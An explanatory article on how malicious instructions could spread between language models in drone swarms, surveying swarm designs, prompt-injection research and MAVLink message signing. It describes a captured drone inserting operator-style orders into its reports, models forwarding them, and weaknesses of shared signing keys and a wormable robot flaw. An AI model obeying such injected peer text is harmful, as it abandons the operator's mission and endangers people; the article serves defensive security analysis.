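# How malicious instructions could spread through drone swarms coordinated by language models

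## Swarms, language models and messages that act as orders

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate to carry out a shared mission, with little human control over any single aircraft. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the audit agency of the US Congress, says a swarm can have anywhere from three drones to thousands. It lists fighting wildfires and finding missing people among the possible civilian uses.

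Researchers have begun to use language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, in drone swarms. The model divides the work among the drones, or the drones exchange messages in ordinary language. Drones in older swarms sent each other numbers, which the receiving drone's program fed into a formula. Messages in ordinary language create a new security problem because a language model may follow them as orders. An attacker who controls one drone might use such messages to redirect its neighbours, which might then redirect others.

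It is unclear how far malicious instructions would spread through a drone swarm, because as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a test on one, real or simulated. The nearest evidence is very recent and comes from simulated ground robots, simulated household robots and software agents that only exchange text. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied simulated ground robots in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, and Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied simulated household robots in *When Prompts Control Robots*. Both teams describe their study as the first of its kind.

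### How a swarm shares out its work

Under GAO's definition, drones in a swarm may fly preset paths, take direction from a ground station or a single control drone, or decide together using shared information. Some roboticists use a stricter definition. *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?* (2017) limits swarms to groups with no command hierarchy, in which each robot acts only on what it senses and hears nearby. Ten drones that take their assignments from one language model would be a swarm under GAO's definition but not under this one. Military usage is as broad as GAO's, and the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes swarms as large groups of drones working together. The broad definition suits this subject better because only some of the designs in question have a central controller.

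Task allocation means deciding which drone does which job. Suppose ten drones are searching a hillside for a missing walker. The operator has divided the ground into a hundred cells, and one drone has to fly over each cell with a camera. Armies already fly missions roughly like this. *Noul război*, a Romanian press account from Mediafax, describes a trial on Salisbury Plain in which soldiers launched up to six drones at a time to scan assigned areas, while swarm software coordinated the drones and sent back the pictures.

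Drones in a conventional swarm allocate cells by exchanging numbers, commonly in an auction. When cell 37 comes up, each drone calculates how many seconds it would need to get there and broadcasts that figure as its bid. Suppose drone 7 bids 40, drone 2 bids 55 and drone 4 bids 90. Every drone applies the same rule, that the lowest bid wins, so they all assign the cell to drone 7 and nobody has to give an order. Each drone also broadcasts its coordinates at short intervals, and the programs on the other drones use them to keep their distance. Both kinds of message have fixed fields, and the receiving program's code determines in advance what each field can affect, so a bid can change which drone takes a cell but can't make the receiver stop searching.

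The weakness of such schemes is rigidity. According to *Multimodal Large Language Models-Enabled UAV Swarm* (Ping, Liang and colleagues, 2025), fixed task sequences and predefined task models work well in surroundings that change little, but struggle when the situation becomes uncertain or the number of machines grows. For example, an auction over search cells has no field for details such as a missing person's red jacket or fear of heights.

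### What a language model adds

A language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. This training is enough for it to break an operator's plain English request into jobs and revise the plan when a drone reports fog. Ping and colleagues describe earlier work in which robots discuss who will do what before they start. *LLM2Swarm* (2024), a proposal for robots that collaborate in natural language, singles out search and rescue as a setting where this could help. A language-model-coordinated swarm is a group of drones in which a language model sets at least some of the tasks or shared decisions. Prototypes exist for more than rescue work. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs reports a weapons test in which a large model delegated a mission to smaller models on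 a ground vehicle and on drones.

*LLM2Swarm* also suggests that language models might improve a swarm's security. There are reasons to doubt this, starting with the model's context.

A language model's context is all the text it reads before producing an output. If drone 7 runs its own model, the context might include the mission's standing rules, the operator's request, a description of what the camera sees and the latest reports from the other nine drones. A report might read, "Drone 4. Cell 36 finished, nothing found. Battery 62 per cent. Moving to cell 46." This report is harmless and lets drone 7 skip cell 36.

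Suppose an adversary has captured drone 4 and now controls it. The drone still has its valid keys, so the other drones accept its messages as authentic. The adversary could begin the drone's next report with a cell number and a battery level, as before, then add in the operator's style that the plan has changed and that whoever reads the message should do something different. The message format doesn't prevent this, because the channel carries free text.

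### Why the model cannot simply tell a report from an order

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents the set-up as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt that describes the task, d is the data, and the two bars mean that the program joins d onto the end of p. For drone 7, p is the rules and the operator's request, and d is the reports from its teammates. The model receives p and d as a single string, so an adversary who controls part of d can write instructions there that arrive in the same form as those in p.

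In SQL injection, an older flaw of this kind, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the visitor's text is added, so the database can never interpret that text as a command. This fix depends on SQL having a grammar that a parser can check. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar, and cites measurements showing that neither careful prompting nor further training reliably makes a model separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that inside the model there is no data and no instruction, and "there is only ever 'next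 token'". He thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming.

Developers label the parts of a model's context to show, for example, which text came from the user and which from an outside tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how those labels affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from that activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifier gave an average probability of being reasoning of 85 per cent under the correct labels, 83 per cent without labels, and 85 per cent when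 the labels said that a user had written them. The classification depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the label.

That conversation was a case study on one model, but Ye and colleagues found similar behaviour in others. In 1,000 attempts to make text-only agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. A tag reading "report from a teammate, for information only" therefore protects drone 7 less than it appears to. If a sentence in drone 4's report sounds like the operator, drone 7 may treat it as though the operator had written it.

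It is less clear how permanent the problem is. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that handle instructions and data through the same internal representation. Others still need to check this strong claim, and even if it holds, it leaves open how rare successful attacks could become. David C says that marking outside content and training models to prioritize genuine instructions can both make attacks less likely to succeed. But Ye and colleagues point to human testers who routinely broke models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks. A captured drone can keep sending reports for hours, so even a low failure rate per message may be too high.

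Cutting drone 4 off from its teammates' models would solve the problem but also end the cooperation. The swarm needs a model that can read untrusted text for information without letting that text change the model's goals or permissions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets this as the goal for research in this area. It treats delimiters, labels and written warnings as good engineering practice, but not as a hard boundary.

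### Prompt injection, and injection that spreads

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's context that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds by how the text reaches the model. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's text is part of the input that goes straight to the model, such as a user's message. In indirect prompt injection, it is in outside material that the system later adds to the context, such as a web page or an email. Robots can also take in text from their physical surroundings, such as a printed notice seen through a camera. In their simulated kitchen, Nagaraja and colleagues modelled direct injection by attaching one set of hostile texts to the task description, and indirect injection by attaching another set to the list of a robot's observations.

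In the search example, tampering with the operator's request would be direct injection. A hostile sentence in drone 4's report is indirect injection for drone 7. One attack can involve both. In the attack described by Huang and colleagues, the attacker speaks directly to a single robot. The other robots receive the hostile content in messages, first from that robot and then from others that forward it.

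A self-propagating instruction is an injected instruction that makes the model reading it pass it on. In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) credit the idea to Lee and Tiwari, who called it prompt infection and studied it among text-only agents, and to Cohen and colleagues, whose Morris II worm spread between email assistants. To spread, the instruction needs a model that follows it and a route from that model's output into another model's context. A swarm that coordinates by exchanging sentences already has such a route by design.

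### A false number and a false sentence

A captured drone in a conventional swarm can do real harm by sending false numbers. Suppose the ten drones average their estimates of the wind. Nine report 6 metres per second and the captured one, drone 4, reports 26, which makes the average 8. An error of size e in one report among n moves the average by e/n, so a bigger error does more damage unless somebody screens for absurd values. The auction is even easier to abuse. Drone 4 bids 5 seconds for cell 37, wins it, and never searches it. If the walker is lying in cell 37, that false bid could lead to their death.

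But the other nine drones are still searching for the walker. They may have a wrong wind speed, or one cell that no drone has searched, but they apply the same rules as before to the next cell. A false wind speed can spread, because a drone that averages its neighbours' values passes on the error in its own value, but the error still concerns only the wind.

A false sentence can change a drone's goal. If the model on drone 7 follows an instruction to leave the area, drone 7 stops searching, even though nobody has touched its hardware or stolen its keys. It is now a deceived drone, an uncompromised machine that acts on hostile text it has read. If its next report repeats the instruction, drone 2 receives it from a second, honest source. This is a problem for any consensus mechanism, a rule by which members reach one common value or decision. Unlike an error in an average, a copied sentence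 need not fade as it spreads.

A language model may ignore a hostile sentence, or paraphrase it into something harmless when it writes its own report, whereas a formula uses a false number every time. Only measurement can therefore show how often the attack works on a model.

### Believing, acting and passing on

When drone 7 reads a hostile report, its language model may believe a claim in the report, follow its instructions, or repeat its content to other drones. Each can happen without the others. "Believe" here means only that the model's later outputs treat the claim as true.

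An adversary can succeed if the drones believe a false message, even if they obey no order. If drone 4 falsely reports that it has finished cell 36, the others will skip the cell. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that hostile data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions. So even a perfect defence against prompt injection, if one existed, would leave the swarm open to false reports. A drone can also pass on a hostile message without believing or obeying it. For example, a drone that relays everyone's reports to distant teammates may forward the message and carry on searching as before.

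Huang and colleagues build part of this separation into their model of a robot, which turns each input into an action and, optionally, an outgoing message. They log whether the robot that the attacker addresses accepted each hostile input and whether it carried the input out. Their "obedience" score is the share of accepted inputs that the robot carried out, so a robot that refused nine inputs out of ten and executed the tenth would score a perfect 1.00. Acceptance here means agreeing to a request, and the study does not measure whether the robot believes what it is told.

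A second score, "infectiousness", counts violations by the other robots and gives more weight to those by robots that received the message through intermediaries. The score doesn't fully separate acting on the message from passing it on, since a robot that forwards the message without breaking a rule adds no violation of its own. Still, the two scores ranked two models differently in the simulated hospital task. Robots running Kimi K2 had an obedience of 0.97 and an infectiousness of 0.52, while those running GPT-3.5-Turbo were less obedient, at 0.73, and more infectious, at 0.65.

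Nagaraja and colleagues count the hostile actions the model attempted separately from those the simulator carried out, because downstream software sometimes fails to execute the model's commands. A drone's flight controller might likewise reject a command to land in a river. That would save the drone, but the drone could still send out the hostile sentence in its next report.

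## Where the language model sits in current swarm designs

Whether a malicious instruction from one drone reaches the language model that steers another depends on how designers connect the model to the swarm. Surveys tend to sort designs by how they make decisions. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026) separates designs that pass a mission through a fixed series of stages, designs with one central dispatcher, designs in which drones choose or negotiate their own tasks, and designs that split a large mission into smaller ones. These categories help engineers who are concerned with workload or scale, but they don't show which messages reach the model. A staged design, for example, might give its model only the operator's request, or it might add reports from every drone.

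How malicious instructions could spread through a swarm depends partly on whose text each language model reads. In some designs, the model reads only the operator's words and translates them into a command with a fixed format. In others, a single language model plans for the whole swarm, reading reports from every drone and assigning actions to all of them. In designs with peer messaging, each drone runs its own model, which reads messages from the other drones' models.

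To see how the designs differ, suppose the operator of the ten-drone search for the missing walker says, "Drone two, survey the gully," while an adversary controls drone 4. Malicious instructions could spread wherever text from drone 4 enters a model that directs another drone.

### A model that only translates

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, built a clear example of a translator. A speech recognition program turns the operator's voice into text, and a small language model turns the text into a record with four fields:

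c = (i, t, p, k)

Here, i is the intent, which the model must pick from a list of 13, including SURVEY, LAND and ABORT. The target, t, is one of five numbered drones, one of three teams, or all drones. The field p holds details such as a place or a type of camera, and k is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1. Conventional software does everything after the model outputs these values.

Rotor noise might make the speech program write "drone too". A number should follow "drone", so the model corrects this to "drone two" and lowers its confidence score by at least 0.1 because the correction is a guess. Ordinary code then checks that drone 2 can carry out a survey in its current state, and compares the score with two thresholds. The code accepts the order if the score is above the upper threshold, requests confirmation from the operator if it is between the two, and requests a repeat if it is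 below the lower one. Critical orders such as ABORT need confirmation at any confidence level. Once the code accepts the record, a planning algorithm works out a route to the gully, and drone 2's flight controller follows it by changing the motor speeds.

The language model never receives a report from drone 4 in this chain, so the adversary cannot use drone 4 to send it malicious instructions. Drone 4 can still send false reports to the rest of the system. The code that checks a drone's state presumably relies on the drone's own reports, so a drone that falsely reported being on the ground could block an order to land. The operator might also see a false report on a screen and give a bad order because of it. Both attacks would work just as well on a swarm without a language model.

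The fixed format also limits a confused model to 117 possible commands, the combinations of thirteen intents and nine targets. But one of these is ABORT for all drones, which is why the confirmation step matters.

The translation is much less reliable than the separation. Ameri and colleagues generated synthetic speech from 14 voice recordings in 11 accents and ran 10,000 trials. With rules for correcting misheard words, the model got both the intent and the target right 63 per cent of the time in background noise, compared with 42 per cent without them. In clean audio the figures were 70 and 51 per cent. The goal was a near-zero "catastrophic failure rate", which measures critical commands that the system executed by mistake. With the rules, it fell from 0.41 to 0.15 in noise and from 0.32 to 0.07 in clean audio.

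They also damaged some of the inputs on purpose, for example by leaving out the drone's name 15 per cent of the time to imitate a mentally overloaded operator. These changes tested accidental errors, and none of the trials included an attacker. The trials ended once the command had been translated, so no drone flew, even in simulation.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator

The Pentagon is paying companies to build something similar for whole fleets. Its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is meant to let one person direct a mixed group of drones, robot boats and ground vehicles in plain language. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, launched a competition for it on 13 January 2026 with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy. The competition offers up to $100 million in awards and has increasingly hard test rounds, and a company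 that fails one can't enter the next (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026).

At least two of the successful submissions to the Pentagon's drone swarm competition included OpenAI's technology, according to *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times that relies on unnamed sources. Two of the sources said the technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. An OpenAI spokesperson said that two of the company's partners had chosen to include its open-source model in their bids, and that OpenAI's own involvement would be cursory.

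One of those bids assigns control of the drones to separate software from Noda AI, but a diagram in the bid puts OpenAI's software between the operator and the machine, in a section labelled "Orchestrator". The diagram, as Bloomberg describes it, doesn't show whether anything the vehicles send back reaches OpenAI's model. Several of Bloomberg's sources said it would be important to restrict generative AI to translation and not let it control drone behaviour.

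The competition's requirements make that restriction harder to keep. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes guidance for companies that includes a sample order to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A language model could translate this order once into a rule that ordinary code applies. But the system must later decide whether an object is a threat and has crossed the line, often using evidence from the vehicles. Code could do this by comparing coordinates, without passing any vehicle's report to the language model. If the language model instead reads contact reports and revises the plan, the orchestrator is a shared planner.

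Breaking Defense expects the software to adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask a human. Under the guidance, the orchestrator must work over intermittent connections and may eventually have to run without cloud access. This doesn't establish which kind of system the competitors have built, but the more the orchestrator has to do on its own, the more information it will need from the vehicles.

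Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) summarizes the latest announcement, dated 19 November 2026, in which the department said it had advanced the programme and would publish the competition's results at the end. The summary names no winners and gives no measurements. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could work with different unmanned systems. ExecutiveGov does not list resistance to hostile messages among the criteria.

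A plain-English interface doesn't mean that the vehicles also communicate with each other in plain English. Breaking Defense describes a separate US military experiment, filmed on 8 January 2026, in which a leader drone directed three others against three simulated tanks. A human chose the targets, and software from the company Auterion coordinated the attack. The article doesn't mention a language model, and a leader doesn't need one to send coordinates to its followers.

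### One planner that reads every drone

A shared planner does more with the order to survey the gully. The model may decide which drone goes, choose the points to photograph and send a second drone if the first finds something. It needs information from the swarm to do this, and designs differ a lot in how much of that information is text.

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a narrow role. The operator types a request, such as to check the houses because one might be on fire. A language model at the ground station writes short programs to carry out the request. It sends an old aerial map to a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text and returns up to 15 points worth inspecting. The ground model shows these points to the operator, then calls a fixed tool that divides them among the drones.

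The tool assigns points one at a time, starting with the farthest, to whichever drone would have the shortest round trip after receiving the point. Each drone then flies to its points, and a small onboard model analyzes a camera frame every 16 metres. The model outputs a probability rather than a sentence in answer to one question, such as whether flames or smoke are visible. When the probability is high enough, the drone sends the frame and its coordinates to the ground station.

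Those reports are where one drone's output could reach a model that directs others. They contain pictures and numbers, which give an adversary less room to insert instructions than free text would, although a picture can show written words. The ground model delegates route allocation, flight and checking in a single tool call, so every route is already assigned by the time the frames come back. A false frame could therefore redirect another drone only if the ground model then planned a second flight.

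Sautenkov and colleagues adopted the fixed tool after an error in a prototype where the language model wrote the allocation code itself. One model silently rescaled the coordinates, which shifted every route. The fixed tool gives the same routes for the same points whichever model runs the mission. That would hold even if hostile text influenced the model, but the model could still choose the wrong points.

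The evaluation covered 255 simulated missions with one to five drones, three commercial or open models for the planning, and four kinds of incident. The swarm located the incident in 244 missions, or 95.7 per cent. In five of the eleven failures the planner had put no point near the incident, and in the other six a drone flew over it but the onboard model failed to report it. A mission needed only one correct frame to count as a success. The drones reported a median of 37 frames per mission, and in the wildfire missions a median of 57 per cent of the reported frames actually showed the fire. The onboard models therefore sent the planner many false reports, even though none of the missions included an attacker.

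*Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called the Web-of-Drones, in which the connection between drones is much more direct. Each drone has a machine-readable description of what it can report, such as its position and battery level, and what it can do, such as take off or fly to a point. One language model looks up these descriptions in a directory, reads the drones' current state and sends each of them commands. It then reads the results and decides what to do next, repeating this until the mission ends.

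To send drone 2 to the gully, the model would first read the drone's position and battery level. It would then send a request to a gateway, the only route between the model and the drones. The gateway checks the format of the request. A small program attached to the drone checks the command again (for example, it rejects a take-off without a positive altitude) and passes it to the autopilot, which drives the motors. The program sends the command in MAVLink, a message standard that the main open-source autopilots support.

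Information also flows the other way, and Iannoli and colleagues' method of counting the model's input shows where it ends up. At step i of the loop, the number of tokens in the prompt is:

T_prompt(i) = T_system(i) + T_user(i) + T_history(i) + T_toolout(i)

The terms represent the standing instructions, the operator's mission, the history so far, and the tool output. A reading from drone 4 enters as tool output and is then kept in the history, so it may still be part of the model's input many steps later, when the model decides where to send drone 7. All ten drones share this context, so a report from one drone reaches the model that commands the other nine in a single step.

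Most of the data the drones send is still structured, mainly coordinates, battery levels and flight modes, and the gateway checks it against a declared format. This makes it harder to insert an instruction, provided the format has no free-text field. The directory may be more vulnerable. The programs attached to the drones register their own descriptions there and update them regularly, and the model reads those descriptions to learn what each device can do. An adversary who controlled one of these programs might be able to change its description as well as its readings, though Iannoli and colleagues don't test this.

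They did test six language models on missions with ten simulated drones, running each combination of model and mission ten times. GLM 4.7 did best overall:

| Mission | GLM 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover an area, with a planning tool | 100% | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Cover an area, without the tool | 70% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Fly in a star formation | 50% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
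| Collect sensor readings and decide whether to irrigate | 90% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

The two area missions are not directly comparable because their success criteria differed. With the tool, every drone had to reach its assigned place and land safely. Without it, only one drone had to take off and land inside the area. Both versions required a flight without collisions. In the version with the tool, GPT-5.2 often got the drones to their places but failed to finish the landing.

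The irrigation mission is the most revealing test of whether a language model could judge reports. The model had to start the irrigation if average humidity was at most 57 per cent or average temperature was at least 30°C. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in 90 per cent of runs but made the right decision in only 40 per cent. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate when it shouldn't, and DeepSeek V3.2 tended not to when it should. None of the four missions had an attacker, so the models got this two-line rule wrong with data that nobody had tampered with. Sautenkov and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, so the success rates may already be out of date.

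Simulated flights with another system also suggest that a planner will act on a misleading report. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that connects language models to simulated and real quadcopters and treats the model as an untrusted commander. The server checks every command, and no aircraft left the permitted zone in 110 simulated trials of geofence violations. Eight of eleven models completed at least 90 per cent of the flying missions in simulation. On real hardware, models from five providers flew a mission they had not seen before, and all ten attempts succeeded.

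In simulation, the models did worse on missions with several steps. Ramos Silva and Burke trace some of the failures to their own software, which tracked only single legs of the flight but described progress in terms of the whole mission. The models acted on these reports, though nobody had written them to deceive. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that whichever component keeps track of the mission should also report on it. The server's adversarial tests target bad commands from the model to a drone, whereas a captured drone sends bad reports to the model. The work also does not extend to a swarm, which Ramos Silva and Burke present as a later step.

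### A model on each drone

With peer messaging, the order to survey the gully goes to models on the drones themselves. Drone 2's model works out where the gully is, and the drone's conventional controller flies it there. The model then sends the other drones a message that drone 2 is taking the gully. Drone 7's model reads the message and chooses another location. Drone 4 can also message drone 7, and its text goes straight into the context of the model that steers that drone.

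If ten drones all read each other's messages, there are 10 × 9 = 90 one-way routes from one drone to another's model. Because each drone both reads and writes messages, a self-propagating instruction could spread along these routes.

*LLM2Swarm* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2024) is an early demonstration of two ways to use language models in a swarm. In the first, a model writes the robots' control programs, mostly before the mission, and the robots then run ordinary code. In the second, each robot has its own model during the mission. The controller puts the robot's sensor readings and the history of messages from other robots into a prompt, then uses the model's response to guide the robot's actions or to message the others.

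Strobel and colleagues tried the second approach with small wheeled robots in a simulator. The robots wandered over a floor representing a field, noted every second whether they were on weeds or crops, and exchanged findings every ten seconds to decide which was more common. To imitate an onboard model, each robot used a separate connection to GPT-4o, a large model on outside servers. To check whether robots could carry their own model, they ran a much smaller one on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. It produced 10 to 12 tokens per second, enough for a short report every few seconds.

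In one showcase, a robot had a fault that made it sense only weeds. Without being told what sort of fault to look for, the other robots compared its readings with their own, noticed that it had found no crops, and suggested an investigation. In another showcase, the robots came across a simulated injured person and asked for human help.

This is encouraging because a swarm that can detect a faulty member might also detect a captured one. But the faulty robot's data plainly disagreed with the other robots' data, while an adversary could send ordinary readings and add a malicious instruction in the accompanying text. Strobel and colleagues offer the showcases as illustrations and give no success rate, so it is unknown how often the robots would have missed the fault.

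The prompt also told the robots to discuss anything unusual, consider messages from other robots, and depart from their original task if they judged it necessary. A robot needs some freedom like this to stop counting weeds when it finds an injured person, but the same freedom makes it easier for a false message about an emergency to pull robots away from their work. Strobel and colleagues recognized the danger and left open whether a user, or even another robot, could reprogram robots through prompt injection.

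More recent designs, such as RALLY and LLM-Flock, combine language models on separate robots with a consensus mechanism. Han and colleagues are cautious about using language models in decentralized swarms. They see the models as adding memory and negotiation to a drone's decisions, with verified control mechanisms still underneath.

### What crosses between drones

Real flights are rare in this field. Ramos Silva and Burke reviewed 22 earlier systems that put a language model in charge of one or more drones, and counted the model families each one used. Only 9 of the 59 combinations of system and model family involved a real aircraft. Designs may also mix the arrangements, as in the weapons test Jacobs describes, where a large model delegated to smaller ones.

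| Design | Who reads whose text | What crosses between drones through a model | Test setting | Adversary in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice parser, Ameri and colleagues | A translator reads the operator's words | Nothing | Synthetic speech, no flight | None; accidental faults only |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | Reportedly a translator in bids with OpenAI's model; otherwise not public | Not public | Live tests, no published results | Not public |
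| UAV-SwarmAgent, Sautenkov and colleagues | A shared planner reads the operator's words and the drones' reports | Camera frames and coordinates, after the planner has set the routes | Simulation, 1 to 5 drones | None |
| Web-of-Drones, Iannoli and colleagues | A shared planner reads the operator's words, device descriptions and every drone's state | Telemetry, sensor readings, event notices and descriptions, throughout the mission | Simulation, 10 drones | None |
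| Command server, Ramos Silva and Burke | One model reads the operator's words and the results of its commands | Not yet a swarm; drone state returns to the model | Simulation and three real quadcopters | Yes, against the checks on commands |
| *LLM2Swarm* | Each robot's model reads the other robots' messages | Free text, every ten seconds | Simulated ground robots | None; one robot had a sensor fault |

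## How a captured, spoofed or deceived drone gains a voice in the swarm

In any design where a language model reads text from the swarm, an adversary first has to get hostile text into a message that the system accepts. The adversary might impersonate a member with an outside device (a spoofed drone), take control of a genuine member (a captured drone), or put hostile text where a genuine member's model will read it, without tampering with the drone itself (a deceived drone). Message authentication, the usual defence, works well against a spoofed drone but does little against a captured or deceived one.

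### Spoofed drones and message signing

Suppose the adversary parks a van near the hillside with a radio that reaches the ten search drones. They control none of the drones, but they can listen, transmit whatever they like and replay messages they have recorded. They can also put "drone 2" in the sender field. The other drones can't detect the forgery from the text, so they need other evidence of who sent the message.

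MAVLink 2 can provide this evidence. It is a version of the message standard that Iannoli and colleagues used to reach their autopilots. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes how a drone and its ground station each store the same secret key, which is 32 bytes long. The sender uses the key to compute a signature for each message:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + CRC + link ID + timestamp)

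The plus signs mean that the program joins the parts end to end. The header includes the sender's number, the payload is the message's content, and the CRC is a checksum that detects transmission errors. The link ID identifies the radio channel, and the timestamp counts ten-microsecond units from the start of 2015. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length. Even a small change to the input produces a very different string.

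The sender attaches the link ID, the timestamp and the signature to the message, but never the key. The receiver does the same calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the signatures differ. It also discards a message whose timestamp is older than the last one from that sender on that link, or more than a minute behind its own clock, which blocks most replays. Without the key, the adversary in the van would have to guess the 48-bit signature, with about one chance in 281 trillion of being right on each guess.

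Many drones may not have this protection. On PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, signing is off by default, and switching it on has no effect until someone loads a key (PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*). Even with signing on, PX4 accepts three kinds of unsigned message, including warnings about nearby aircraft and possible collisions, because the devices that send them may not support signing. Protection against replays is also weaker after a restart. PX4 saves the latest timestamp only when it shuts down properly, but most people switch a drone off by pulling the battery, so the saved timestamp usually dates from when someone loaded the key.

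Signing also doesn't encrypt messages, so the adversary in the van can read every one and learn how the operator phrases orders, which would be useful if they later captured a drone. Drones whose models exchange sentences may send them over a different channel, which would need its own signing.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the key produced this exact message. It doesn't show that the message is true.

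### One key for the swarm, or one for each drone

The simplest arrangement is to give every drone the same key. MAVLink's guidance is to create a key on one machine, often the ground station, and share it with other trusted devices over a secure connection. MAVLink's standard C and Python libraries support only one key per link, although the protocol allows more.

If all ten drones share one key, a signature shows that the sender has the key but not which member of the swarm it is. An adversary who captures drone 4 can therefore sign messages as drone 2 or as the ground station. PX4 stores the key in a file on the SD card, where anyone holding the card can read it, so the adversary doesn't need to keep drone 4 flying. They could copy the key to the radio in the van, which would then be a spoofed drone whose messages pass the signature check.

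One way to limit the damage is to give each pair of members its own key. Ten drones and a ground station make 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs, so there are 55 keys, and each member holds ten of them. An adversary who captures drone 4 gets its ten keys but still can't pose as drone 2 in a message to drone 7, because drone 4 never had the key those two share.

Pairwise keys work less well when drones relay messages. If drone 2 forwards a report from drone 4, drone 7 can't check where the report came from. With digital signatures, each drone signs its messages with a private key that it never shares, and the other members check the signature with the matching public key. Drone 7 can then verify that drone 4 wrote the report, however many drones have relayed it.

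A signature shows where a message came from only while the text stays the same. If the language model on drone 2 summarizes drone 4's report, drone 2 signs the summary as its own message. Any hostile instruction that remains in the summary then has a valid signature from an uncompromised drone, and that signature doesn't show that the instruction came from drone 4.

Separate keys also make it easier to expel a captured drone. With digital signatures, the operator can tell the rest of the swarm to stop accepting drone 4's key, instead of replacing a shared key on every drone. PX4 accepts a new signing key only over a USB cable, so replacing a shared key would mean landing the whole swarm during the search.

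If the ground station and the drones sign messages with separate keys, ordinary code can check who is allowed to give orders. If a message names the ground station as its sender but carries drone 4's signature, the code can reject it before any model reads it. But the adversary can avoid this check by sending a correctly labelled report from drone 4 that contains a sentence in the operator's style. The signature is valid, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the label "from drone 4" may have little effect on how the model treats the sentence.

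### Captured drones, and the Unitree flaw

An adversary who has captured drone 4 controls its keys, its sensor readings and everything it sends. The other drones can verify that a message is recent and came from drone 4 unaltered. They can't tell from the message whether the operator still controls drone 4 or whether it searched cell 36, because a false report could be identical to an honest one, including its signature. To check the report, the swarm would need other evidence, such as images from a second drone's camera.

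An adversary can take over a drone without physically capturing it if its software has a serious flaw. The best-known recent example involves ground robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up the robots' Wi-Fi (IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025)). The flaw gave an attacker within Bluetooth range complete control of two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. The connection was encrypted, but Unitree had written the same keys into the software of all these robots, and Makris had published the keys that July.

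Makris and Finisterre called the flaw "wormable", meaning an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots in range and take them over without human help. IEEE Spectrum describes this as a possibility and doesn't report an actual outbreak. Unitree said on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more flaws in the G1 and showed how a compromised robot could attack others nearby (Paganini, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, 2026). The record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classes one of them as missing authentication for a critical function (*CVE-2026-76640*, 2026). On 28 August, The Hacker News reported that Unitree's accessible guidance contained no verified fix for either flaw (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

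The Unitree case concerns a software worm, which is code that copies itself from one machine to another by exploiting a programming error. Every robot the worm infects becomes a captured robot. The worm works whether or not the robot has a language model, but only on robots with that error, and the manufacturer can stop it by correcting the error. The case is therefore not evidence that hostile instructions can spread between robots in ordinary language.

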